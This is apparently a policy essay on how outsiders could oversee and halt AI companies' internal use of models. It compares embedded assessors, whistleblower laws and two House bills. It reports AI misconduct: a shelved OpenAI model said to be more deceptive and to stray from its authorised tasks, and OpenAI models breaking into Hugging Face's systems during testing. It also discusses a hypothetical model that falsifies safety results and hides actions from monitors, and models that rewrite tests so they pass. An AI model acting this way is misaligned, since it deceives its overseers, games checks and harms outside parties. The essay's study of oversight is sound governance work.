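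Byrne was in effect asking to become a cleared overseer. He has a good case, since Anthropic's stated worry about rivals doesn't apply to a committee that keeps the secret, and the company had already trusted six outsiders with the evidence. Anthropic might answer that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians have reasons to talk. A Commons committee can formally demand documents, but it has little practical means of making an American company hand them over.

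Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September for publishing as much of the evidence as possible in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She points out that scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, so an assessor's verdict rests heavily on judgment. If outsiders can't see the evidence, they can't tell a rigorous assessor from a friendly one, and companies have an incentive to hire the friendly one. She accepts some redaction to protect intellectual property. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it withheld its prompts and code, but she thought it published enough for a careful reader to interpret the incident about as well as she could.

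An assessor can still get results under these limits. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that rated the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research as "very low". METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence that had since appeared, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. For example, the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR expected the public version to change in response. This influence was useful, but it concerned the wording of a report, and nobody was asking Anthropic to give up a model.

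### The White House accord

Several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic describes one of the commitments as a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch its own failures, are due by 31 January 2027.

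A company that ignored these dates would face no known penalty under the accord, though it might under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. A company that told investors it had an outside auditor when it had none could face a fraud case. Officials could also punish the company informally, and AI companies would take that threat seriously after the June export order and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. But the President could also choose to overlook a missed voluntary deadline, and nobody outside the White House could insist on a penalty.

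*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is "plausibly true", although the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised on 12 September. If it is, a few pilots lasting weeks or months are enough to meet the first deadline. The accord is not known to require a company to act on an auditor's findings. The proposed FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license the assessors.

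### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Companies sometimes stop a model themselves. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

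The decision must have cost OpenAI sales, and it is some evidence that a company's safety staff can prevail over its commercial interests. But the decision was about a release, so OpenAI could shelve the product and still let its engineers use the model to write code or run experiments. The reports do not say whether it did.

The reported faults would be at least as worrying inside the company, where a model may be able to change training code. Some internal use would still be sensible, since researchers can't find out why a model deceives people without running it. It is useful to distinguish studying the model from relying on its work.

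OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the shelved model had helped to build Astra, customers would have learned little about that influence from a public announcement about the shelved model. Apollo's pilot covers internal use, so Apollo's staff may be able to ask about such influence the next time OpenAI cancels a release.

### Who may talk, and to whom

An employee or assessor who thinks the company is hiding a danger may want to tell someone without waiting for a report. The law protects some of these disclosures, mostly those made privately to the government.

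| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A developer's employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, or managers |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected violation of law | A government agency, or managers |
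| Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible violation of securities law | The Commission |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Anyone | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public |

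SB 53 is the most useful of the American laws here because the danger need not involve a crime. In the hypothetical case, a member of the company's safety team could take the falsified results to the Attorney General. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe the danger was serious, but wouldn't have to prove that the company's leaders were wrong to think it small. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents doesn't get this protection and would need to suspect the company had broken a law.

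The embedded assessor is in a weaker position than the safety team, because SB 53 protects employees of the developer and an assessor works for METR or Apollo. The assessor could still use the 2016 trade secrets law if the company had broken SB 53 itself, for instance by failing to report the model's deception. But that law gives immunity only from trade secret claims, so the company could still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against someone reporting a crime or a violation to the authorities, but the assessor would have to report without knowing whether it would.

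None of these American laws protects someone who goes to a newspaper. The EU directive can protect them if they reasonably believe that the breach presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities have failed to act in time. This is the closest current law comes to a right to warn the public. The directive covers work connected with Europe, and the report must concern a breach of the AI Act or another listed law, so an engineer in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

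### Can a company wait it out?

Some people think embedded assessors have real leverage because AI companies want to avoid bad publicity. A company that is selling shares, negotiating with governments and recruiting scarce researchers has a lot to lose from a report that it ignored falsified safety results. METR's November report reached a parliamentary committee in about three weeks, even though most of its best evidence was missing. Managers may also fix problems earlier if they know that six outsiders can see their messages and logs and could report what they find.

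Threatening to resign can be more powerful still, if enough people do it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

Six assessors walking out would have nothing like that effect. The company would lose no research, and the assessors could no longer examine the model. Their departure would matter mainly as a signal, which would be stronger the more they could explain. If many of the company's own researchers left with them, the leaders would have to listen, but in 2023 the staff used that power to overrule an overseer. Employees who hold valuable shares in a company that is ahead of its rivals might well do so again.

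Delay also helps the company. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within about two months of the news that OpenAI had shelved its predecessor. At that speed, a report that takes a month to write and another month to clear might describe a model that the company has already replaced. The company's leaders could then truthfully say they no longer use that model, even though it may have helped train its replacement.

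This makes publication a better remedy for a lasting practice, such as letting models grade their own safety tests, than for one model that should stop running this week. The practice will still be in place when the report comes out, and customers, investors and legislators can keep asking about it. In the hypothetical case, the company would look bad if it redacted the essential facts, but its leaders could keep using the model while it and the assessors argued over the draft.

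## Two bills that would let the US government order a halt

No agreement between an AI company and its assessors gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a model. Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the US government that power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a frontier model, including its internal use, and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Neither had become law by early December.

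That month, OpenAI models under internal evaluation had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face told the public first, and OpenAI gave its own account five days later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (Parshall, 2026). In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier, so it was not simply a reaction to the break-in.

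### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. This basic tier has no minimum revenue. Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, had complained that the discussion draft would have exempted a laboratory with many investors but no sales. Removing that exemption matters for oversight of secret AI work because such a laboratory might well keep its best model internal.

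Every developer in the basic tier would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the department a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. Parshall puts about five companies in this top tier.

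A halt depends on catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must either help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft, or evade the control of its developer or user.

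### Forty-five days, then ninety

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover all or part of the activity, which would allow a partial restriction like the one Judge Walton placed on the NSA's phone records.

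The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close to allow that, the Secretary must explain this in writing. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts no more than 45 days.

The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The department has to hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. The provisional order expires after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first. If a company asked for a hearing the day after receiving the order, the order would expire by day 38 unless a final order had already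 replaced it.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after the hearing or after the company has let the ten days pass. He must set out the facts and his reasons in writing. If the department has published methods for measuring the danger, he must also include a technical assessment that uses them. A final order lasts 90 days. He can renew it any number of times for up to 90 days, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A halt could therefore last 135 days before he had to justify it again.

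Every order must state the conditions for ending it and, if the company could fix the problem, how to do so. The Secretary must rescind the order once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. The company can apply to have the order rescinded, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained no such provisions.

Except on constitutional grounds, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must issue a schedule within ten days and can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the company never gets a review on non-constitutional grounds.

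The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety, each with a justification. It doesn't require him to publish provisional orders. A halt as short as the 18 days in June could begin and end during the provisional stage, and the public might see only the decision lifting it. Nobody outside would notice the suspension of an internal model, whereas customers notice at once when a company withdraws a popular product.

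Congress would hear sooner, because the Secretary must send it a copy of any emergency order, including a provisional one, within three days. The recipients are the Senate's commerce committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both chambers' judiciary committees. These are sensible choices for regulating a business, but they exclude the intelligence committees, whose members and staff have the most practice at judging secret evidence. The Secretary may attach a classified annex, so the omission could matter when his evidence comes from a spy agency.

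The bill sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each violation of an order, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court to compel obedience. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, would risk up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

### Copies and successors

The bill is written to prevent a company from evading an order by renaming the model or changing it slightly. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any version the company makes by altering the model's weights, whether by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another model. It also covers any model developed after the company receives the order that learns in substantial part from the halted model's outputs, weights or internal calculations. This applies whatever the new model's size, so the company couldn't teach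 a small model to imitate the halted one and use that instead.

The order also binds the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and helps break it. A cloud provider that knowingly kept the model running could face the same penalties.

These rules leave a large gap for internal research. A halted model may have designed the experiments, written the training code and chosen the data for its successor without supplying the text the successor learns from. The company could argue that such a successor isn't derived from the halted model. In the earlier hypothetical, the model mostly designed experiments and wrote code. A successor the company finished before the order arrived would also fall outside the rule. The Secretary could name the successor in the order, but he would need to know that it existed and find that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk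 of its own.

### An assessor who can only refer

An independent verification organization would be a private assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, that checks whether a very large developer is controlling catastrophic risks. It would be a cleared overseer with much firmer rights than today's embedded assessors. The company would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in internal use, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. In return, the company could impose reasonable confidentiality rules.

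The assessor must report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted version. It may remove only what is reasonably necessary for purposes such as protecting trade secrets or security, and the department can review redactions that officials think go too far. Anthropic had wider discretion over METR's November report.

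If the assessor recommends changes, the company would have 14 days to describe what it will do, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill would punish a company for failing to answer, but not directly for rejecting the advice. The department's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

A different rule applies if an assessor determines that a model falls short of acceptable safety in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The assessor must then refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. It can't stop the model while it waits. The bill also sets no deadline for reaching the determination, so an assessor could spend weeks deciding whether a danger is imminent before the 72 hours begin.

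This would still let the overseer in the hypothetical case, who knew about the falsified results but had promised to keep them secret, tell someone with the power to act. In the most serious cases, it would require the overseer to do so.

The company would choose its assessor, and the bill doesn't stop it from switching to another licensed assessor. To limit favouritism, the department must check that assessors are independent of the AI industry. It must also revoke the licence of an assessor that approves models that turn out to be unsafe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives assessors a good reason to document problems. The bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may help them report bluntly but removes one reason to be careful.

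Only top-tier developers have an assessor. Smaller developers send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who has no duty to pass them to the Secretary. Parshall also objects that the department cannot subpoena documents and must rely on what companies volunteer. He is right about the smaller developers but overstates the problem for the largest, because the department can order an extra assessment at any time and demand the evidence behind an assessor's report.

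His comparison with aviation is still useful. Pilots can report near misses in confidence, and after a crash the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence. In 2022 the government created a similar board for cyberattacks, but it had no statutory basis or subpoena power. Its investigation of a break-in at Microsoft was well regarded, but the administration dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, while it was still investigating another attack.

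### Lawful federal activity and the exclusivity clause

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If an intelligence agency used a company's model in a lawful operation, the danger from that operation wouldn't be grounds for the Secretary to halt the model. The company's own use of the model would still be covered.

This is defensible, since a Commerce Secretary shouldn't be able to shut down a military operation. But the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether an activity was lawful, and after 2001 they approved the CIA's interrogation techniques. Oversight of the government's secret AI work would remain with the intelligence committees, which can't issue halt orders either.

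The exclusivity clause limits officials outside the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another route to act on that ground, the action would be unenforceable, and the company could sue immediately without waiting for a final order.

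This would make it harder, though not impossible, to repeat the June letter. An official could say he was worried about foreign military users or some smaller danger. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, and the two courts that considered the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic disagreed about the government's motive.

Parshall suspects that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive branch. He points out that a rogue model would also involve the FBI, the Pentagon and the government's cybersecurity agency, and that the bill doesn't explain how they should work with Commerce. Officials could settle much of this in advance, but if they don't, a company's lawyers might use the exclusivity clause to challenge another agency's attempt to stop an attack in progress.

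### The AI Kill Switch Act: being able to stop

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, starts with the engineering needed to halt a model, because a halt order achieves little if the company can't carry it out. Halting a model can be difficult when thousands of copies are running or when hospitals or power companies depend on it.

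It would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider milder measures too, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

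The Secretary could order a company to act if he determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. He would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though he wouldn't need their agreement, and the order would have to be proportionate. An incident counts if the model does any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
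- does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down
- pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Homeland Security would then have to check this through an audit, data from the company's systems, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. The FRONTIER Act gives nobody a specific duty to check, though its assessors might notice a halted model still running at one of the largest companies.

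The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and he has five days to answer. If he doesn't answer, the request fails. Asking him to reconsider doesn't suspend the order. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Like the June letter, the bill sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions under which the Secretary must lift it.

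The penalties are higher than in the FRONTIER Act, but there is no prison term. Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violated the rules on emergency orders, and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability. The department would first have to offer the company a hearing. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

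### Would it reach an internal model?

The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company that operates an AI system, offers "such technology" to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must have been worth more than $100 million. The bill therefore does not cover a laboratory with no customers, however capable its model.

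The bill is harder to interpret for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells some models and keeps another to itself. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill doesn't apply to the internal one, because no third party uses it and it earns nothing. If the phrase means expensive AI systems in general, the company is covered because of the models it sells, and the Secretary could order it to shut down any of its large systems, including one it has never released.

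The broader reading is more persuasive. Under the narrow reading, the bill would not cover a new model until at least the January after its release, because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. Fable 5 would not have been covered in June 2026, three days after its release. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) lists the June shutdown as one of two incidents the bill addresses.

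The same press release weakens the case that the bill covers internal models, because it describes the bill as covering incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". Several of the supporters it quotes also talk about deployment. A company's lawyers would cite this wording. Homeland Security could settle much of the argument, possibly in the companies' favour, because the bill tells it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

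### Would it reach the Hugging Face incident?

Lieu's office also gives the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill. The exclusion for tests is a serious obstacle, but the requirement to have customers may not be, because the office names the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, from a family that OpenAI was bringing to market that summer.

The bill excludes incidents that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing", which might cover this one because OpenAI was evaluating its models when they reached Hugging Face's systems. The government could answer that the test ended when the models left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing "in a controlled environment". Another company's live systems aren't part of a controlled environment, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be tested.

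OpenAI would reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or limit to controlled environments. It could add that a model trying to complete its assigned test is pursuing the goal its developer intended, even if it does so in a way nobody wanted.

A court might well side with the government, given the sponsors' stated aim and the damage a contrary ruling would do to the bill. But a company that had just lost control of a model could spend the first days of the emergency arguing about what "testing" means. Some exclusion is necessary, because researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it and shouldn't have to report it each time they succeed. The sponsors could solve the problem by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

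The FRONTIER Act handles this better at the reporting stage, because its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, with no exception for tests. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but Parshall interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and he wants the sponsors to make that explicit. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, responded to the incident by seeking new language on containment.

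To order a halt, though, the Commerce Secretary would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The break-in is not known to have caused harm on that scale, so he would have to treat it as evidence of what the model might do next.

### The two bills compared

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
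| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Purely internal model | Covered expressly | Disputed if the company sells other models; not covered if it sells none |
| Events during testing | Covered | Excluded |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| Check on obedience | No specific duty | Audit, inspection or other forensic review |
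| First appeal | Hearing within the department, decided within 30 days | Request to the Secretary, decided within 5 days |
| Court review | After a final order | On a petition filed within 60 days |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days, to four named committees | A report, with no deadline or named committee |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobedience | $10 million a day per violation | $20 million a day |
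| Prison | Up to 10 years | None |

In the hypothetical case, where a model falsified safety results and managers kept using it, each bill is strong where the other is weak. The FRONTIER Act plainly covers the model, but the Secretary would have difficulty linking false figures to a single incident that could kill dozens of people. He could argue that the model has wide permissions, that it has deceived the people checking it, and that nobody can now trust the evidence that it is safe. The company would reply that nothing bad has happened.

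Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the deception alone might be enough, because hiding an action from a monitoring system counts as an incident even if it does no harm. But the company would deny that the bill covered an internal model. It might also claim that the exclusion for testing covers falsified test results. That argument is weak, because the model was acting as a researcher at the time and many of the results weren't from tests of the model itself.

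Passing both bills as written wouldn't combine their strengths, because the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause overrides any other law that doesn't expressly mention it, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. Homeland Security might avoid the clause by arguing that its order responds to a past incident and not to an imminent risk, but in a real emergency the order would probably respond to both.

### Could a Secretary abuse the power?

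The FRONTIER Act would give its halt power to the official whose office sent the June letter. An administration that disliked a company could suspend its best model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, before a judge could ordinarily review the decision. OpenAI took about two months to replace a model it had shelved, so a company could lose much of its lead in 45 days.

The sponsors could fairly reply that the administration has already shown it can use export rules to stop a model without a deadline, a published reason or a hearing. Compared with that, the bill restrains the administration. It also forbids the Secretary to issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so he can't keep a company shut down by issuing one order after another. These protections are good against a long abusive halt but weaker against a short one, because the only hearing takes place within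 the Secretary's own department.

A Secretary could also abuse the power by not using it. Under the bill, he "may" issue an order, so he could ignore a referral about a company whose executives were friends of the President. He wouldn't have to give reasons, and the committees might never hear about the referral, because the duty to notify Congress begins only when he issues an order. State attorneys general can sign up to receive referrals, which would make a cover-up harder, but they couldn't order a halt themselves.

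Leaving the final decision with an official is reasonable, because a private assessor shouldn't be able to shut down a major company's research. That doesn't justify excusing the official from answering the assessor in writing.

### Vague triggers

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is already a risk of future harm, so the definition, read literally, doesn't require the harm to be close. A Secretary could apply it to almost any very capable model. A cautious judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require proof that disaster was days away. The power would then be nearly useless against a model that was slowly corrupting a company's research.

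The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold. Models fairly often pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by rewriting a test so that they pass it. If each case counted as a loss of control, Homeland Security could find grounds to act against every major developer.

Supporters of both bills could say emergency laws need some flexibility, since nobody can list in advance every way a model might become dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act also requires a proportionate response, so a minor incident shouldn't lead to a shutdown. Technical assessments could make decisions under the FRONTIER Act more consistent, but they are compulsory only if the department has published methods, and the bill doesn't require it to publish any.

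### One official deciding

Each bill leaves the decision to a single cabinet secretary, who probably won't be an expert on AI. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Commerce Secretary can overrule that advice. The Under Secretary would also be a poor check on the Commerce Secretary, who would make the appointment without Senate confirmation or a fixed term and could dismiss the Under Secretary at will. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the job. Parshall adds that the bill provides no money for it.

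Two decent arguments favor a single decision-maker. A board may take too long in an emergency, and voters can more easily hold an administration responsible for a named official's choice than for a committee's. Congress would also find it hard to create an independent board. According to Parshall, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June, so a President could probably fire the board's members.

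Judges are the obvious alternative because the President can't fire them. They already handle secret applications in the surveillance court, and a judge could review an emergency order within days without delaying its start. The FRONTIER Act postpones ordinary court review until a final order, but its sponsors could allow earlier review without changing much else in the bill.

### Where the bills stand

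The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Subramanyam hoped for a committee vote in September. But on 16 September, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, wouldn't commit to a date and said a vote might not come until 2027, according to Mark's *No AI regulation until next year* (2026). "I'm not saying nothing will happen," Guthrie added.

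*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. It also reports that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

By late November, Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reports that it would create an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed official, which would address part of the complaint about the Under Secretary. It would also allow "corrective orders" when a company leaves serious risks unaddressed. Such orders could suit the hypothetical case better than an emergency power, because the falsified results are a serious problem even if no disaster is imminent.

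Three other House members published their own outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). No committee vote on the AI Kill Switch Act had been reported by early December, although Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

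Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. If they expire, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Faisal reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January, and that Frank Pallone, who is likely to replace Guthrie as chairman, favours stronger oversight. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation.

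## What an enforceable halt on internal AI use would require

Whoever reintroduces the two bills in 2027 can learn from many earlier attempts to control secret work.

| Case | Who decides | Trigger | Internal AI use covered? | Time to effect | Can it stay secret? | Review | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Section 8 procedure | Committee, then the Senate if the President objects | Public interest in publication | Can expose it, not stop it | Days to weeks | No | Senate can reconsider | None for the activity | No known Senate vote |
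| Funding cutoff | Congress, by law | Any reason | Only work the government pays for | Usually months | Yes, in a classified annex | President's veto | Spending becomes illegal | Officials evaded the Contra ban |
| Pentagon blacklisting | Defense Secretary | Supply chain risk | No | Up to six months | Was public in 2026 | Courts | Lost sales | Anthropic kept using its models |
| Criminal referral | Prosecutors, then a court | Suspected crime | Only if someone broke a law | Years | The referral can | Trial and appeal | Prison or fines | One Iran-Contra defendant went to prison |
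| US surveillance court | Judge | Agency needs permission | No | Immediate | Yes | Government can appeal | Unauthorised surveillance is a crime | Restricted phone-record searches in 2009 |
| Dutch regulators | TIB beforehand, CTIVD during some operations | Unlawful operation | No | Before the start, or immediate | Yes | Council of State, in some cases | Service must destroy data | TIB rejected 206 requests in 2025; CTIVD had stopped nothing by that December |
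| Commerce letter, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Foreign staff only | Hours | Yes, unless the company reveals it | Licence request or lawsuit | Civil and criminal | Two models offline for up to 18 days |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Broken duty or serious systemic risk | Disputed | No deadline | Customers would notice | Court of Justice | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No known restriction yet |
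| California and New York laws | Nobody can order a halt | Missed or false reports | Yes | Reports due in 1 to 15 days | Summaries can | Courts | Up to $1 million or $3 million | Reports only |
| Embedded assessors | The company | Whatever the company accepts | Yes, within an agreed scope | Up to the company | Yes | None | None | Anthropic cut much of METR's evidence |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | On delivery | Provisional orders can | Department hearing, then court | $10 million a day per violation; prison | Not law |
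| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | Past incident | Disputed | As soon as practicable | Company must warn users | Secretary, then court | $20 million a day | Not law |

Overseers with the best access usually can't compel anyone. METR's staff, for example, can use Anthropic's internal tools but can't stop a training run. Officials who can compel usually depend on others to tell them what is happening. Lutnick took two models offline in an evening, but he was acting on a flaw that Amazon's researchers had found. Judge Walton could have ended the phone records program, yet much of what he knew about it came from the NSA.

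Companies and agencies often control what outsiders see, and they show more to people who have no power over them. CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight committee, is a partial exception because Dutch law gives it both direct access to the intelligence services' computers and a limited power to stop operations. A law on internal AI use would also have to make access compulsory. It could then let an overseer investigate and an official decide whether to order a halt, as long as the overseer had to refer serious findings to the official and the official had to answer in writing.

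### Naming internal use in the law

As the June letter showed, officials can achieve a lot without a clear legal basis. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could make companies slow frontier development today with almost no preparation. They wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, a week after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked in an open letter for tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

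A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's website objected that no existing statute mentions training runs or how a company divides its computing power. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days when it had to. The first reader's point matters more for internal use than for products, because a company that doubts an order is legal can keep using an internal model while its lawyers argue, and no customer will notice.

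The law should therefore mention internal use explicitly, as the FRONTIER Act does. It should also cover laboratories that sell nothing, and define internal use by what staff and software do with a model. Otherwise, companies will call the same work "research" or "testing", as they may in Europe.

### A trigger that an overseer can prove

The FRONTIER Act requires an official to predict a catastrophe. The rule that Lifland and colleagues consider ideal would also depend on prediction. Outside assessors would estimate the risk a company imposes on humanity's survival, and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. No assessor could show a judge that the risk was 1.2 percent rather than 0.8 percent. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such a subjective rule is less robust against malicious or incompetent officials.

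An overseer could prove simpler facts from a company's logs:

- the model falsified a safety result that influenced a decision, or hid an action from the people monitoring it
- the model changed its own permissions, or gained access to its own weights, without authorisation
- managers kept relying on the model after learning of either problem
- the company refused the overseer access or skipped a required test

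The last of these is necessary because a company that expects a bad result would otherwise have a reason not to look. The condition about influencing a decision would exclude trivial cases, such as a model that cheats on a coding exercise nobody uses.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, also wants the government to set thresholds in advance by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. It points out that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance might still agree on what to do if it reaches a certain point. But writing the definitions will take work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, nobody has settled which incidents count.

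### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

The company shouldn't decide whether to halt, because stopping would hurt its business. A cabinet secretary is a doubtful choice too, since the government buys these models, wants American developers to win, and has spent much of 2026 fighting one of those developers in court. A judge with cleared technical staff would be more independent. In an emergency, an official could order a halt based on the overseer's evidence. The halt would end after a week unless the judge had heard both sides and confirmed it.

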